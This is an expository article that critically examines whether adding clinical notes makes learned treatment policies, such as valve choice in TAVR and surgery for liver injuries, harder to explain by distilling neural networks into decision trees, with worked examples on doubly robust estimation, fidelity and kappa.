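# Clinical notes and the explainability of learned treatment policies

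## How a treatment policy is learned from tables and notes

A treatment policy is a rule that recommends a treatment based on what a hospital knows about a patient. Hospitals already have many such policies, in guidelines and in their doctors' habits. For some years, researchers have also been learning policies from old patient records. Software estimates how each past patient would have fared under each available treatment, then fits a model that picks the treatment with the best expected result.

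Patient records contain tabular data and clinical notes. Tabular data are the structured fields, such as age, laboratory values and diagnosis codes. Clinical notes are free text, including radiology reports and nursing notes. A tabular policy takes only the structured fields as input, while a multimodal policy also takes the notes. The obvious reason to include notes is that they often contain information the fields don't capture, such as a radiologist's doubts about a scan.

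Adding clinical notes to the data a treatment policy is learned from could make the policy harder to explain. A hospital committee that has to approve such a system will want to know why it recommends surgery for one patient and not for the next. One way to find out is to build a simple, transparent copy of the model, such as a small decision tree, and read that instead, but notes could also make the model harder to copy. Amram, Dunn and Zhuo (2020), in *Optimal Policy Trees*, write that transparency arguably matters more for treatment policies than for ordinary prediction, because the model recommends actions with direct and often serious consequences.

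There is little direct evidence, and most of it comes from one study with two datasets. In *Multimodal Prescriptive Deep Learning*, Bertsimas, Everest and Stoumpou (2025) trained what they call a prescriptive neural network with and without notes, then fitted decision trees to its recommendations. In the preprint, they presented it as the first prescriptive method to handle multimodal data. In the journal version, published under the same title in 2026, they call it "among the first" and give different improvement figures in the abstract.

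The larger dataset covers 2,127 patients who had a transcatheter aortic valve replacement (TAVR), in which a cardiologist inserts an artificial heart valve through a blood vessel. The two main products are Edwards Sapien, which a balloon expands, and Medtronic Evolut, which expands by itself. Between 7 and 18% of patients then need a permanent pacemaker, and the aim is to choose the valve that makes this least likely. *Towards Optimal Valve Prescription for Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement (TAVR) Surgery* (Paschalidis, Stoumpou and colleagues, 2025), by a largely overlapping team, studies the same choice without notes. It cites two estimates of what a pacemaker adds to the cost of care, about $10,200 and $23,600, and links pacemakers to higher long-term mortality. It also says that no clear guideline settles the choice, and that a doctor's past experience with one product can sway it.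 The smaller dataset covers 722 patients with liver injuries. The choice there is whether to operate, and the outcome is whether the patient survives.

### From a record to a row of numbers

A neural network takes numbers as input, and the tabular fields are already close to numeric. Bertsimas and colleagues rescale every numerical field to the range from 0 to 1. If patients' weights run from 40 to 140 kg, for example, 80 kg becomes 0.4. A field with unordered categories becomes a set of yes/no columns, and an ordered grade becomes a number, such as 1 to 5. Anyone can trace each of these columns back to a field in the record.

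The notes first go through Clinical Longformer, a language model for long medical texts that Li, Wehbe and colleagues introduced in *Clinical-Longformer and Clinical-BigBird* (2022). They built it by further training Longformer, a general-purpose model, on about 2 million notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients. Language models cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Earlier clinical models could take only 512 tokens at once, because they compared every token with every other one, and the memory this needs grows with the square of the text's length. Longformer compares each token mostly with its neighbours and compares only a few tokens with the whole text, which raises the limit to 4,096.

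The difference matters for hospital text because the average discharge summary in MIMIC-III has 1,435 words, far more than the older limit allows. Some records exceed even the newer limit of 4,096 tokens. In one test set that Li and colleagues used, the average record had about 1,460 tokens and the longest nearly 21,000. They cut off the texts that exceeded the limit. Much stronger language models now exist, and Bertsimas and colleagues point out that any pretrained one could replace Clinical Longformer.

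The model turns each patient's text into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. But a doctor can't look up "heavily calcified valve" at a position in the list, because nothing in the training ties a particular position to a particular finding.

768 extra columns is also a lot for datasets of this size. The liver dataset has fewer patients than the embedding has coordinates, and half of those patients go into the test set. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore shrink the embedding to 32 numbers with principal component analysis. Picture every patient's embedding as a point in a space with 768 dimensions. The method finds the straight line through the centre of the cloud along which the points spread out most, then the line at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. A patient's position along line number k is

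c(k) = w(k,1) · (e(1) − m(1)) + … + w(k,768) · (e(768) − m(768))

where e is the patient's embedding, m is the average embedding over all patients, and the weights w give the direction of the line. The first 32 positions stay and the rest go. Each one that stays is a note component.

A note component can mix all 768 coordinates, so compression does not make the text easier to interpret. The method also does not use treatments or outcomes. It keeps whatever varies most between texts, which might be disease severity or the style of the person who dictated the report. It could easily discard a rare phrase that should change the treatment. Bertsimas and colleagues call compression optional and use it because it makes the network more stable and easier to train.

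The researchers then append the 32 note components to the tabular columns, so each patient is one long row. A tabular policy gets the same row without those 32 entries.

Tables can also contain information from clinical notes. Paschalidis and colleagues wrote code that extracted measurements from physicians' imaging reports and put them into ordinary columns, so their "tabular" policy already uses some of what doctors wrote.

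### Estimating outcomes that nobody observed

For each past patient i, the data contain the row x(i), the treatment t(i) they received, and the outcome y(i), which is 1 for a death or a pacemaker and 0 otherwise. The outcome under the other treatment is missing. A patient who needed a pacemaker after getting a Sapien valve might have been fine with an Evolut, but there is no way to know. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2014) describes the same gap in web advertising, where a site can record whether a visitor clicked on the ad it showed, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one.

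Learning a policy requires filling this gap, because a new policy is useful only if it sometimes departs from what the doctors did, and the records contain no results to score those departures by. The next step is therefore to build a reward matrix, a table with one row per patient and one column per treatment, in which the entry Γ(i,t) is the estimated outcome for patient i under treatment t. Despite the name, a lower "reward" is better in both medical datasets.

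One way to fill the table is to train one model on the Sapien patients and another on the Evolut patients, then apply both to every patient. Dudík and colleagues call this the direct method. Its predictions can be biased because doctors do not assign treatments at random. If sicker patients get surgery more often, a model trained only on surgical patients will underestimate how well surgery works. In the valve data, Paschalidis and colleagues checked the ten features that best predicted which valve a patient received. Six of them differed significantly between the Sapien and Evolut patients, including the size of the ring of tissue that the valve sits in.

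The doubly robust estimate tries to correct for this. Amram and colleagues set it out in three steps. One model estimates the propensity p(i,t), the probability that a patient like i receives treatment t. Separate outcome models, one per treatment, give the predicted risk ŷ(i,t). Then a formula combines them:

Γ(i,t) = ŷ(i,t) + [ (y(i) − ŷ(i,t)) / p(i,t) if patient i received t, otherwise 0 ]

For a treatment the patient did not receive, the entry is just the prediction. For the treatment the patient did receive, the formula adds the prediction error, scaled up more when the treatment was less likely. To avoid making the models look better than they are, Amram and colleagues estimate each patient's propensities with a model that was not trained on that patient's data, which is called cross-fitting.

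Suppose the predicted risk of death with surgery is 0.20, the probability of surgery is 0.25, and the patient had surgery and died. The entry is

0.20 + (1 − 0.20) / 0.25 = 0.20 + 0.80 / 0.25 = 3.4

The entries are meaningful only when averaged over many patients, because a single entry can fall outside the range of a probability. This patient's "risk of death" is 3.4, and if the patient had survived, it would have been 0.20 − 0.20/0.25 = −0.6.

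Suppose the outcome model is wrong and the true risk with surgery is 0.40 for patients like this one. Of 100 such patients, about 25 have surgery and 10 of those die. The surgery column then holds ten entries of 3.4, fifteen of −0.6, and seventy-five of 0.20 for the patients who had no surgery. These add up to 40, an average of 0.40, so the correction gives the true risk even though the model's prediction was wrong.

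The estimate is also correct on average when the outcome model is right and the propensity model is wrong. Suppose the outcome model gives the true risk of 0.20, but the propensity model gives 0.50 instead of 0.25. Of the 25 surgical patients, the five who die get 1.8 each and the twenty who survive get −0.2 each. The other 75 patients keep 0.20, so the average is again 0.20. The name comes from the fact that the estimated value of a policy is correct on average if either model is right. If both are wrong, there is no such guarantee.

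Reweighting makes the estimate noisier. Dudík and colleagues prove a limit on how far a single term can deviate when outcomes lie between 0 and 1. With propensities of at least 0.25, the limit is 5 in either direction, and it grows as the smallest propensity shrinks. With a propensity of 0.05, the term for the patient who died would be 16.2, as much as 81 patients would contribute at the predicted risk of 0.20. Liu, Chou and Pang (2026) identify this as the weak point of all reweighting methods, because estimates of policy value have high variance when some treatments are rare for some patients.

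Researchers can limit extreme entries by setting a minimum propensity, but this also limits the reweighting. Paschalidis and colleagues report a minimum propensity of one. With p = 1, the formula returns the observed outcome for the treatment received and the raw prediction for the other, which removes both the extreme entries and the reweighting. In the example with a true risk of 0.40, the average would be 0.25.

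That makes the outcome models important, and theirs were weak. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the complication than to a random patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. Their four outcome models scored 0.47, 0.59, 0.60 and 0.63. This is perhaps unsurprising, since only 473 patients had received an Evolut valve, 72 of them needed a pacemaker, and the team had to divide these between a training half and a test half. The scores come from the study without notes, so they do not carry over directly to the prescriptive neural network, but they give an idea of how hard it is to predict pacemakers from fields like these.

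The test patients' outcomes under the other treatment are missing too, so the test set needs its own reward matrix. A small test set would give a poor one, which is why the data are split evenly. Bertsimas and colleagues divide their data in half for the same reason. They also compute the test-set matrix twice, once from the tabular fields alone and once from the fields and notes. Notes can therefore affect the result both as input to the policy and as input to the estimates used to score it.

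### Training the network

With the reward matrix in hand, the goal is easy to write down. Amram and colleagues look for the policy τ that makes the total

Γ(1, τ(x(1))) + Γ(2, τ(x(2))) + … + Γ(n, τ(x(n)))

as small as possible: look up each patient's entry under the treatment that the policy recommends, and add them up. They search for a decision tree that does this directly.

A neural network cannot minimise the total in this form. Training works by nudging the network's weights in whatever direction lowers the total, and here a tiny nudge either changes nothing or flips a patient from one treatment to the other. There is no slope to follow. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore have the network spread its recommendation over the treatments. The last layer has one output z(t) per treatment, and a function called softmax turns these into positive shares that add up to 1:

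σ(t) = exp(z(t)) / (sum of exp(z(j)) over all treatments j)

The network then minimises the average, over all patients, of

σ(1) · Γ(i,1) + σ(2) · Γ(i,2) + …

which is the expected outcome if one drew each patient's treatment at random according to the shares. In actual use nobody draws anything. The recommendation is the treatment with the largest share.

If a patient's entries are 0.10 for Sapien and 0.20 for Evolut, and the network outputs 1 and 0, softmax gives shares of 0.73 and 0.27. The patient then contributes 0.73 × 0.10 + 0.27 × 0.20 = 0.127 to the average. Increasing Sapien's share lowers this figure, so training pushes the weights in that direction. With two treatments, the strength of the push is the product of the two shares times the difference between the two entries, here 0.73 × 0.27 × 0.10, or about 0.02. If the Evolut entry were 3.4, the push would be 33 times as strong.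 One patient who died after an unlikely treatment can therefore affect the weights as much as dozens of ordinary patients.

A share of 0.73 for Sapien does not mean that the valve has a 73% chance of working, nor does it measure the patient's prospects in any other way. The network does not output risks. It is also not trained to imitate the doctors, whose past choices affect it only through the reward matrix. A hospital could require a higher share than usual before the system recommends a particular treatment.

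The policy network is a plain feedforward network, in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a nonlinear function. Bertsimas and colleagues tune its size separately for each dataset and find that deeper networks do not necessarily do better. They set aside about 15% of the training half and stop training when results on those patients stop improving. Because both the split and the random starting weights affect the results, they repeat everything over five splits with five networks each, for a total of 25 networks per type of model.

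### Three questions to keep apart

The word "interpretable" can mean either that a person can read the model or that a simple model can copy it. The resulting policy can be interpretable in both senses and still give bad advice.

The policy of Paschalidis and colleagues is a single decision tree. It first splits patients by whether they have a defect in the heart's electrical conduction, then by a few heart measurements and the patient's weight, and ends in six groups with one recommended valve each. A cardiologist can follow the tree and object to a particular branch. Nobody can do that with the weights of a neural network, whether it is tabular or multimodal, so adding notes is not what makes the network unreadable.

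Bertsimas and colleagues fit a decision tree, which they call a Mirrored OCT (Optimal Classification Tree), to the network's recommendations. How often the tree and the network recommend the same treatment shows how closely the tree copies the network. Some networks can be copied exactly. Tsiourvas (2025), in *Optimization in Deep Learning*, describes a prescriptive network that divides patients into regions with flat boundaries, gives everyone in a region the same treatment, and can be translated into an equivalent decision tree. But an exact copy with thousands of branches would be no easier to read than the network, and neither would a short tree that splits on numbered components of the notes, such as component 14.

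A policy can be easy to read and copy, yet give nearly worthless advice. When Paschalidis and colleagues set stricter limits on the size of their trees, they often got a tree with no branches, which prescribed the Sapien valve to everyone. Looser limits produced thirteen different trees that all looked better than current practice. The one they chose agreed with the other twelve on between 71% and 85% of patients. Two readable trees learned from the same hospital's data can therefore recommend different valves for many patients, and reading them does not show which is right. The team chose among three finalists by asking which best fitted current medical knowledge, and says that a randomised trial would be a more rigorous test.

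## Copying a policy into a decision tree and scoring the copy

People can't understand a policy network by reading its weights, but anyone with access to the network can enter a patient's data and see which treatment it outputs. Distillation uses these outputs to train a simpler model, called the surrogate, until its outputs are much the same as the network's.

Bertsimas and colleagues run each trained network on its training patients and note which treatment gets the largest share for each patient. They then fit a decision tree that predicts this prescription from the patient's row. The tree only compares values with thresholds, so it uses the fields in their original units, which keeps the splits readable. In a tree for type 2 diabetes, one branch recommends metformin alone for patients with at least four visits, an average HbA1c (a measure of blood sugar over the past few months) below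 8.582 and an earlier HbA1c below 9.15.

Copying a policy is easier than learning one because no labels are missing. The network can produce a prescription for any row, including rows from patients whose outcome nobody recorded. The tree isn't trained directly on outcomes, so it can copy a bad policy as easily as a good one.

Using the prescription as the label discards the share the network gave each treatment. A patient for whom surgery got a share of 0.51 gets the same label as one for whom it got 0.99, so the tree may use up splits on patients for whom the network gave the treatments nearly equal shares. The alternative is to fit the tree to a number, such as the estimated benefit of treatment, and apply a cut-off afterwards.

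### How the tree picks its splits

Decision trees are usually grown greedily. The algorithm tries every possible first split, keeps the one that best separates the labels, then does the same within each resulting group, and never revises an earlier choice.

A greedy tree-building algorithm can fail to copy even a very simple policy. Suppose a network recommends the Evolut valve to patients who have either a small valve ring or a conduction defect, but not both, and the Sapien valve to everyone else. Of 100 patients, 25 have both features, 25 have neither, 25 have only the small ring, and 25 have only the defect. Splitting on either feature gives two groups of 50, each with 25 Evolut and 25 Sapien patients, which is the same even mix as before the split. The algorithm may therefore stop, or split on an irrelevant field that happens to look slightly useful. Yet a tree that splits on ring size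 and then on the defect copies the network perfectly with four leaves.

An Optimal Classification Tree, a method that Dimitris Bertsimas and Jack Dunn published in 2017, scores the whole tree at once. Apart from a scaling factor, it minimises

(share of patients with the wrong label) + α · (number of splits)

subject to a maximum depth. In a mirrored tree, "wrong" only means different from the network's prescription. The penalty α sets the price of complexity: with α = 0.01, an extra split has to correct more than 1% of the patients to be worth adding. A maximum depth of 3 allows at most eight leaves.

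If the search finds the best tree, low agreement means that no tree within those limits can copy the network much better. There are far too many possible trees to check, so the software usually starts from many random trees and improves each one split by split. This tends to find better trees than greedy growth does, but it does not guarantee the best one.

### Measuring fidelity

Write τ for the network's policy and g for the tree. Over n patients, fidelity is

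F = (number of patients with g(x(i)) = τ(x(i))) / n

This formula gives training fidelity when applied to the patients used to fit the tree, and held-out fidelity when applied to new patients. A tree with one leaf per patient would have perfect training fidelity but could still predict the network's recommendations for new patients poorly. The agreement figures that Bertsimas and colleagues report for their mirrored trees are training accuracies. Held-out fidelity would have been easy to add, because it only requires running both models on the test half and doesn't need a reward matrix.

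A tree can also have high fidelity without distinguishing between patients. Suppose the network recommends surgery for 150 of 1,000 patients and recommends against it for the other 850. A tree with no splits that recommends against surgery for everyone has a fidelity of 85%. Calculating agreement separately for each of the network's recommendations reveals the problem, since agreement is 100% for the 850 patients and 0% for the 150.

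Cohen's kappa puts the same correction into one number. It compares the fidelity F with the agreement E that one would expect if the two models recommended each treatment as often as they do now, but independently of each other:

κ = (F − E) / (1 − E)

For the constant tree, E = 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85, so κ = 0. Suppose another tree recommends surgery for 150 patients, and the network also recommends it for 90 of them. The two models disagree on 60 + 60 patients, so fidelity is 88%, only three points higher than the constant tree's. But E falls to 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and κ rises to 0.135/0.255, or about 0.53. If the network and the tree had each split the patients evenly between the treatments, a fidelity of 88% would have given a κ of 0.76.

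Constant trees occur in practice. In the liver data, the trees that Bertsimas and colleagues fitted to tabular networks used 86% of the available treatments on average. There were two treatments, so each tree used either half of them or all of them. For the average to be 86%, seven of the 25 trees must have assigned the same treatment to every patient.

### How closely trees copy tabular models

Bertsimas and colleagues also tested four datasets without notes, each with between about 10,000 and 97,000 rows. Training fidelity ranged from 91.5% to 98.0%. The second-highest figure, 96.9%, is for the decision whether to inflate a balloon in the aorta of a badly bleeding patient. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the networks recommended the balloon. If they recommended it for 3% of patients, a tree that never recommended it would score 97%.

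Trees can do noticeably worse than this even when the model they copy is simple. In *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF*, Santana, Katayama and colleagues (2026) analysed four randomised drug trials for a form of heart failure in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood with each beat. For each trial, they built a model that scores how much a patient should gain from the drug compared with placebo. The score is a weighted sum of fields such as diabetes, kidney function and blood pressure. They then fitted a tree of depth 3 to the scores.

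The trees reached an R-squared of 0.54 to 0.67. R-squared is 1 when the tree reproduces every score exactly and 0 when it does no better than giving everyone the average score. A sum of dozens of small terms is easy to write down but hard for a tree to reproduce, because a tree can produce only as many different scores as it has leaves.

The tree and the model put 77.6% to 82.3% of patients in the same group, either higher or lower predicted benefit. If the cut is at the median, as it is elsewhere in the study, chance agreement is about 50% and the kappas are roughly 0.55 to 0.65, higher than in the surgery example with 88% fidelity. The groups are not treatment recommendations. In the trial of isosorbide mononitrate, the tree predicts a benefit in only one of its leaves, so a patient in the "higher" group might still be better off without the drug. Santana and colleagues describe no separate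 test of the trees on new patients, so these are best read as training figures too.

In *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Distillation for Hypothetical State-Intervention Targeting Under Budget Constraints* (October 2026), Acharva and Yener asked which people with obesity, high blood glucose or a history of smoking a health programme should prioritise if it can reach at most 70% of them. The interventions are hypothetical because the data record states such as obesity, not assigned treatments. The researchers used two kinds of causal forest, which combine many trees, to estimate how much each person would benefit. They then fitted single trees with at most 12 leaves to these estimates and compared the trees' output with the estimates on the 40% of people they had set aside.

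The single trees reached an R-squared of 0.61 to 0.85 against the forests. Acharva and Yener also copied the original models into small random forests, with six trees each in the obesity experiment. These small forests had an R-squared of 0.79 and 0.80 against the original models, but they were still hard to read, so Acharva and Yener summarised each one with a shallow tree. The paper's figures of 0.892 and 0.792 for this experiment measure how well the shallow trees reproduce the small forests, not the original models.

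R-squared is a poor guide to who is selected. In the glucose experiment, 76 people in the held-out group were eligible and the programme had room for 53. The causal forest and its single tree had a Jaccard similarity of 0.738 (the number of people selected by both divided by the number selected by at least one). If each filled all 53 places, they shared 45 people and each picked eight the other left out. Two random selections of 53 would share about 37. Fidelity was 79% and kappa was about 0.50.

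The disagreements matter most near the cut-off, where a small change in the score changes the decision. Acharva and Yener compared how the models ranked people, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). Across all eligible people, the six single trees scored between 0.57 and 0.81. Close to the cut-off, they scored between −0.37 and 0.60, and three of the six scored 0.12 or below. A tree gives everyone in a leaf the same score, so it can do little to separate people with similar estimated benefits.

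### Why a poor copy can be a good policy

The glucose tree's selection differed from the forest's by eight people, yet an estimated 73.1% of people would be free of diabetes under the tree's selection, compared with 72.7% under the forest's. The difference is well within the noise, but it raises the question of how a copy can differ on so many people without an apparent loss in outcome.

Patients on whom two policies agree contribute the same amount to both policy values, so only the disagreements count. If V is the average entry of the reward matrix under a policy, measured on the same patients as the fidelity F, then

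V(tree) − V(network) = (1 − F) · d

where d is the average difference between the tree's entry and the network's entry among the patients on whom they disagree. Say they disagree on 20% of patients. If the two treatments have the same estimated risk for those patients on average, d is 0 and the values are identical. If the tree's choice has a risk five points lower, the tree beats the network by one point overall. Many disagreements may be near ties, where the choice hardly affects the estimate.

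High fidelity does not guarantee a similar value either, because doubly robust entries can be extreme, like the 3.4 for a patient who died after an unlikely operation. If a tree disagrees with the network on two patients in a hundred, and both patients' entries are 3.4 instead of 0.20, the average rises by 0.064, or 6.4 percentage points of estimated risk.

In the four purely tabular datasets of Bertsimas and colleagues, some losses are small and others are large. Improvement here means the estimated gain, measured on the test half, over what doctors, or in one case a shop, actually did.

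| Decision | Training fidelity | Improvement, networks | Improvement, trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of strawberries | 98.0% | 110.9% | 110.2% |
| Balloon in the aorta | 96.9% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Treatment of spleen injuries | 92.0% | 20.5% | 15.7% |
| Diabetes drugs | 91.5% | 4.0% | 3.9% |

The spleen and diabetes trees copy their networks about equally well, but the spleen trees lose nearly a quarter of the improvement, while the diabetes trees lose almost none of it. Bertsimas and colleagues report an average loss of 1.38 percentage points, nearly all of it from the spleen data.

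In the liver data, the trees did better than the networks they copied. With outcomes estimated from the tabular fields, the tabular networks reduced estimated mortality by 16.3% and their trees by 24.9%. Both figures vary by about ten points between data splits, so the gap could be partly due to chance. It could also come from imperfect copying, since the trees differed from the networks on about 12% of the training patients. The trees' recommendations varied less from run to run than the networks', which Bertsimas and colleagues attribute to the trees being too simple to capture the networks fully. If a network has partly learned the noise in its reward matrix, a small tree may leave some of that noise out.

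A similar value is therefore weak evidence that one model has copied another. In their smoking experiment, for example, Acharva and Yener sorted people into six clusters by background characteristics and ranked the clusters by estimated benefit. The resulting policy did not use the causal forest's estimates, yet its estimated value was 0.775, compared with 0.774 for the forest.

### Whether the copy explains the network

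Bertsimas and colleagues conclude from the tabular results that interpretability reduces performance only slightly. That is a fair argument for using the tree in place of the network. The tree's branches would then be the actual rule behind each recommendation, and it would no longer matter how closely the tree resembles the network. But it would need to be compared with trees learned directly from the reward matrix.

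A high estimated value for the tree is a much weaker argument for using the network and showing doctors the tree than for using the tree itself. With a held-out fidelity of 80%, the tree recommends a different treatment from the network for one patient in five. The tree cannot explain the network's recommendations for those patients, however high its estimated value is. A hospital could run both models and flag the disagreements, but it would still have no explanation for the flagged patients, many of whom may be the borderline cases that doctors most want explained.

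Even when a tree and the original model agree on a patient, they can reach the same recommendation through different fields. If older patients tend to have worse kidneys, a tree that splits on age can imitate a network that responds to kidney function. Something like this may have happened in Santana and colleagues' analysis of the sildenafil trial. The caption to their tree describes splits on diabetes, mitral valve leakage and smoking, but their list of variables indicates that the sildenafil model uses none of the three. The main text describes a different tree, which splits first on swelling and has the same fidelity scores, so one of the descriptions is presumably a mistake, but the scores alone can't show which. To check more directly whether the original model uses a field, one can change that field in a patient's row, run the model again and see whether its output changes.

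## What was measured when notes were added

Bertsimas and colleagues fitted a mirrored tree to every policy network, with and without notes, for both the valve choice and the liver injuries. The trees for the multimodal networks could also split on note components, so any drop in agreement is not because the trees lacked access to the notes.

The training half included about 1,063 patients for TAVR and 361 for the liver injuries. Each figure below is an average over 25 networks or 25 trees.

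### Agreement fell a little in both datasets

The trees agreed with the networks on this share of the training patients, with the standard deviation across the five splits:

| Dataset | Tabular networks | Multimodal networks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAVR | 79.03% ± 3.09 | 75.73% ± 0.69 | 3.3 points |
| Liver injuries | 87.66% ± 3.50 | 84.07% ± 3.11 | 3.6 points |

In the TAVR data, the average tree differed from its tabular network on about 223 training patients and from its multimodal network on about 258. In the liver data, the corresponding numbers were about 45 and 58.

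These drops are small for so few splits. Each is about one standard deviation of the tabular figure, so a moderately low tabular split would score about the same as an average multimodal one. If the split averages were independent, the standard error of the drop would be about 1.4 points for TAVR and 2.1 for the liver data. The drops would then be 2.3 and 1.7 standard errors, and with five splits on each side, neither would be significant at the usual 5% level.

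Even that calculation understates the uncertainty, because any two random halves of one dataset share about half their patients. If both kinds of network used the same five splits, though, comparing them split by split might give a clearer answer than comparing two averages. Agreement probably falls when notes are added, since it fell in both datasets, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

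Notes also can't explain why the valve networks are hard to copy even without them. Agreement for the tabular valve networks is 79.0%, already 12.5 points below the diabetes networks, which had the lowest agreement of the four purely tabular datasets. Adding notes lowers agreement by another 3.3 points. So about four-fifths of the gap between the diabetes trees and the multimodal valve trees exists before notes are added. For the liver data, it is about half. Comparing the 76% for valves with notes to the 92% for diabetes without them would therefore overstate the effect of notes.

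The low valve figure is odd because small datasets should make training agreement easier to reach. The example trees in the preprint have a maximum depth of 7, which allows up to 128 leaves. That is one leaf for every eight valve patients in the training half, compared with one for about every 140 spleen patients. A tree that large could memorise many individual recommendations, but the penalty on extra splits evidently prevented this.

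### The networks disagree with each other too

A figure of 76% means more next to the agreement between two networks trained in the same way. Bertsimas and colleagues do not report this directly, but their stability figures put a limit on it. For each patient, they took the recommendations of all 25 networks and computed the standard deviation. With two treatments coded as 0 and 1, it is

√(q · (1 − q))

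where q is the share of networks that recommend treatment 1. It is 0 when all the networks agree and 0.5 when they split down the middle. Averaged over the valve patients, it was 0.406 for the tabular networks and 0.424 for the multimodal ones.

Two networks picked at random differ on a given patient with a probability of about 2 · q · (1 − q), which is twice the square of the standard deviation. The average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so two multimodal valve networks, whose average standard deviation is 0.424, differ on at least 2 × 0.424², or 36%, of patients.

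Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that their networks are stable, partly because other methods vary about as much. That conclusion is generous, because a variation of 0.424 is close to the scale's maximum of 0.5. The valve a patient received would depend heavily on which of the 25 networks the hospital installed.

A mirrored tree matches its own network on 76% of the training patients, which is a higher share than a second network would match across all patients. Paschalidis and colleagues found similar disagreement among policy trees learned from tabular data for the same decision. The tree they chose agreed with the other twelve on 75% of patients on average. Much of what a mirrored tree fails to reproduce may be detail that would change with a different split of the data.

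In the liver data, two multimodal networks differ from each other on at least 21% of patients by the same calculation, while the trees differ from their own networks on 16% on average.

### Nearly half of the multimodal liver trees have no branches

Bertsimas and colleagues report that the liver trees fitted to multimodal networks used 76% of the available treatments on average. By the same calculation as before, 12 of these 25 trees prescribed a single treatment to everyone, compared with seven of the trees fitted to tabular networks. In the valve data, one multimodal tree and no tabular trees did so.

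Every network recommended each treatment to some patients, so a constant tree's fidelity is the share of patients who get its network's more common recommendation, as in the surgery example, where fidelity was 85% and kappa was zero.

This makes the drop from 87.7% to 84.1% hard to interpret. Suppose constant trees agree with their networks on 80% of patients and branching trees on 90%, whether or not the networks use notes. The average would be 87.2% with seven constant trees and 85.2% with twelve, so two points of the drop would come only from having more trees that don't distinguish between patients. That would still be a loss of explanation, and arguably a worse one than a 3.6-point drop suggests, because constant trees don't show why one patient gets surgery and another does not.

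The twelve constant trees must all have prescribed the same treatment. If even one had prescribed the opposite treatment from the other eleven, every patient would have had at least one of the 25 multimodal liver trees recommending each treatment, and the standard deviation of each patient's recommendations would have been at least √(0.04 × 0.96), or 0.196. The average across patients was only 0.103. By the same arithmetic, the 25 trees together chose the constant trees' treatment in at least 89% of their recommendations.

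The treatment the trees usually recommended was also the one doctors had chosen most often. The trees' recommendations differed from the treatment actually given for 31% of patients. If all 25 trees had recommended the common treatment for every patient, 31% would be the share of patients who had received the other treatment. Since up to 11% of the recommendations were exceptions, that share is between 20% and 42%. It is unclear from these figures whether the common treatment was surgery or no surgery.

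The trees' apparent stability has the same cause. When notes were added, the average standard deviation of the liver trees fell from 0.219 to 0.103, while that of the networks barely changed, from 0.334 to 0.320. The trees' lower deviation doesn't mean that notes make the explanations more reliable, because a rule that ignores the patient gives the same answer every time.

The trees' 84% agreement with the networks can also be compared roughly with that of a rule with no branches, which would give every patient the more common treatment. The trees gave the less common treatment in at most 11% of cases and disagreed with the networks on about 16% of the training patients, so the networks can have given it in at most about 27%. The rule would therefore have agreed with the networks on at least about 73% of patients, and possibly on more than 84%.

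The liver tree printed in the preprint splits on two note components and two fields, one for other circulatory or respiratory symptoms and one for pain in the throat or chest. It must be one of the thirteen trees that branch, so a reader who saw only that example would overestimate what a typical tree can show.

### Estimated outcomes improved, by an amount that depends on the scoring

Agreement says nothing about whether the recommendations got better. Bertsimas and colleagues measure that on the test patients as

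improvement = (total for actual treatments − total for recommended treatments) / (total for actual treatments)

Both totals come from the reward matrix. The preprint's formula takes the absolute value of each patient's difference, which would count harm as a benefit. This is probably a misprint, because some other methods in the study have negative improvements, which this formula could hardly produce.

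Every model was scored with both versions of the test-set matrix, one estimated from the fields alone and one from the fields and notes. The table gives the improvements in percent, with standard deviations across splits.

| Outcomes estimated from | Model | TAVR, tabular | TAVR, multimodal | Liver, tabular | Liver, multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | Network | 3.4 ± 5.1 | 8.7 ± 6.8 | 16.3 ± 10.1 | 32.5 ± 12.4 |
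| Fields | Tree | 4.8 ± 6.2 | 10.1 ± 9.0 | 24.9 ± 9.9 | 35.0 ± 6.8 |
| Fields and notes | Network | 20.5 ± 3.9 | 32.2 ± 7.5 | 25.3 ± 5.1 | 40.3 ± 14.7 |
| Fields and notes | Tree | 21.3 ± 10.4 | 34.5 ± 9.8 | 37.5 ± 5.9 | 45.1 ± 4.2 |

The multimodal models do better in every row. For the networks, notes add between 5 and 16 points, depending on the dataset and the scoring. The smallest gain, 5 points for valves when outcomes are estimated from the fields, is well within the spread between splits. The other gains are more convincing, at two to three standard errors by the same rough calculation as before.

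The choice of reward matrix has an even larger effect on the valve results. The same tabular valve networks, making the same recommendations for the same patients, improve outcomes by 3.4% under one matrix and by 20.5% under the other. Scoring them with notes adds 17 percentage points, more than training them with notes adds under either matrix.

Paschalidis and colleagues observed a pacemaker rate of about 14 in 100 in their valve data. At that rate, the multimodal networks would prevent about 1.2 pacemakers per 100 patients when outcomes are estimated from the fields alone, and about 4.5 when they are estimated from fields and notes. The figures in the preprint's abstract, 32% for valves and over 40% for liver injuries, both come from the more favourable matrix.

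A decent argument for preferring that matrix is that estimates using the notes should be less biased if the notes record why a doctor chose one treatment over the other. But 32 more columns make it easier for the outcome models to fit noise in a small dataset. The test data cannot show which effect is larger, because nobody observed how these patients would have done under the other treatment.

### Most valve patients would get the other valve

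The multimodal valve networks recommend a different valve from the one the patient received in 61% of cases, and their trees do so in 65%. The tabular networks do so in 46%. Tossing a coin for each patient would change 50% of the valves, so the networks with notes and their trees depart from the doctors' choices more often than chance would.

The reward matrix contains only a prediction for any treatment a patient did not receive. For about six in ten valve patients, the estimated benefit of the multimodal policy therefore depends on an outcome model's prediction for a valve they never got.

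In Paschalidis and colleagues' data, 73% of patients had received a Sapien valve. If the proportion was similar here, switching every Evolut patient to Sapien would account for only 27 of the 61 points. At least 35 in every 100 patients would have to move from Sapien to Evolut, which has far fewer past patients to learn from.

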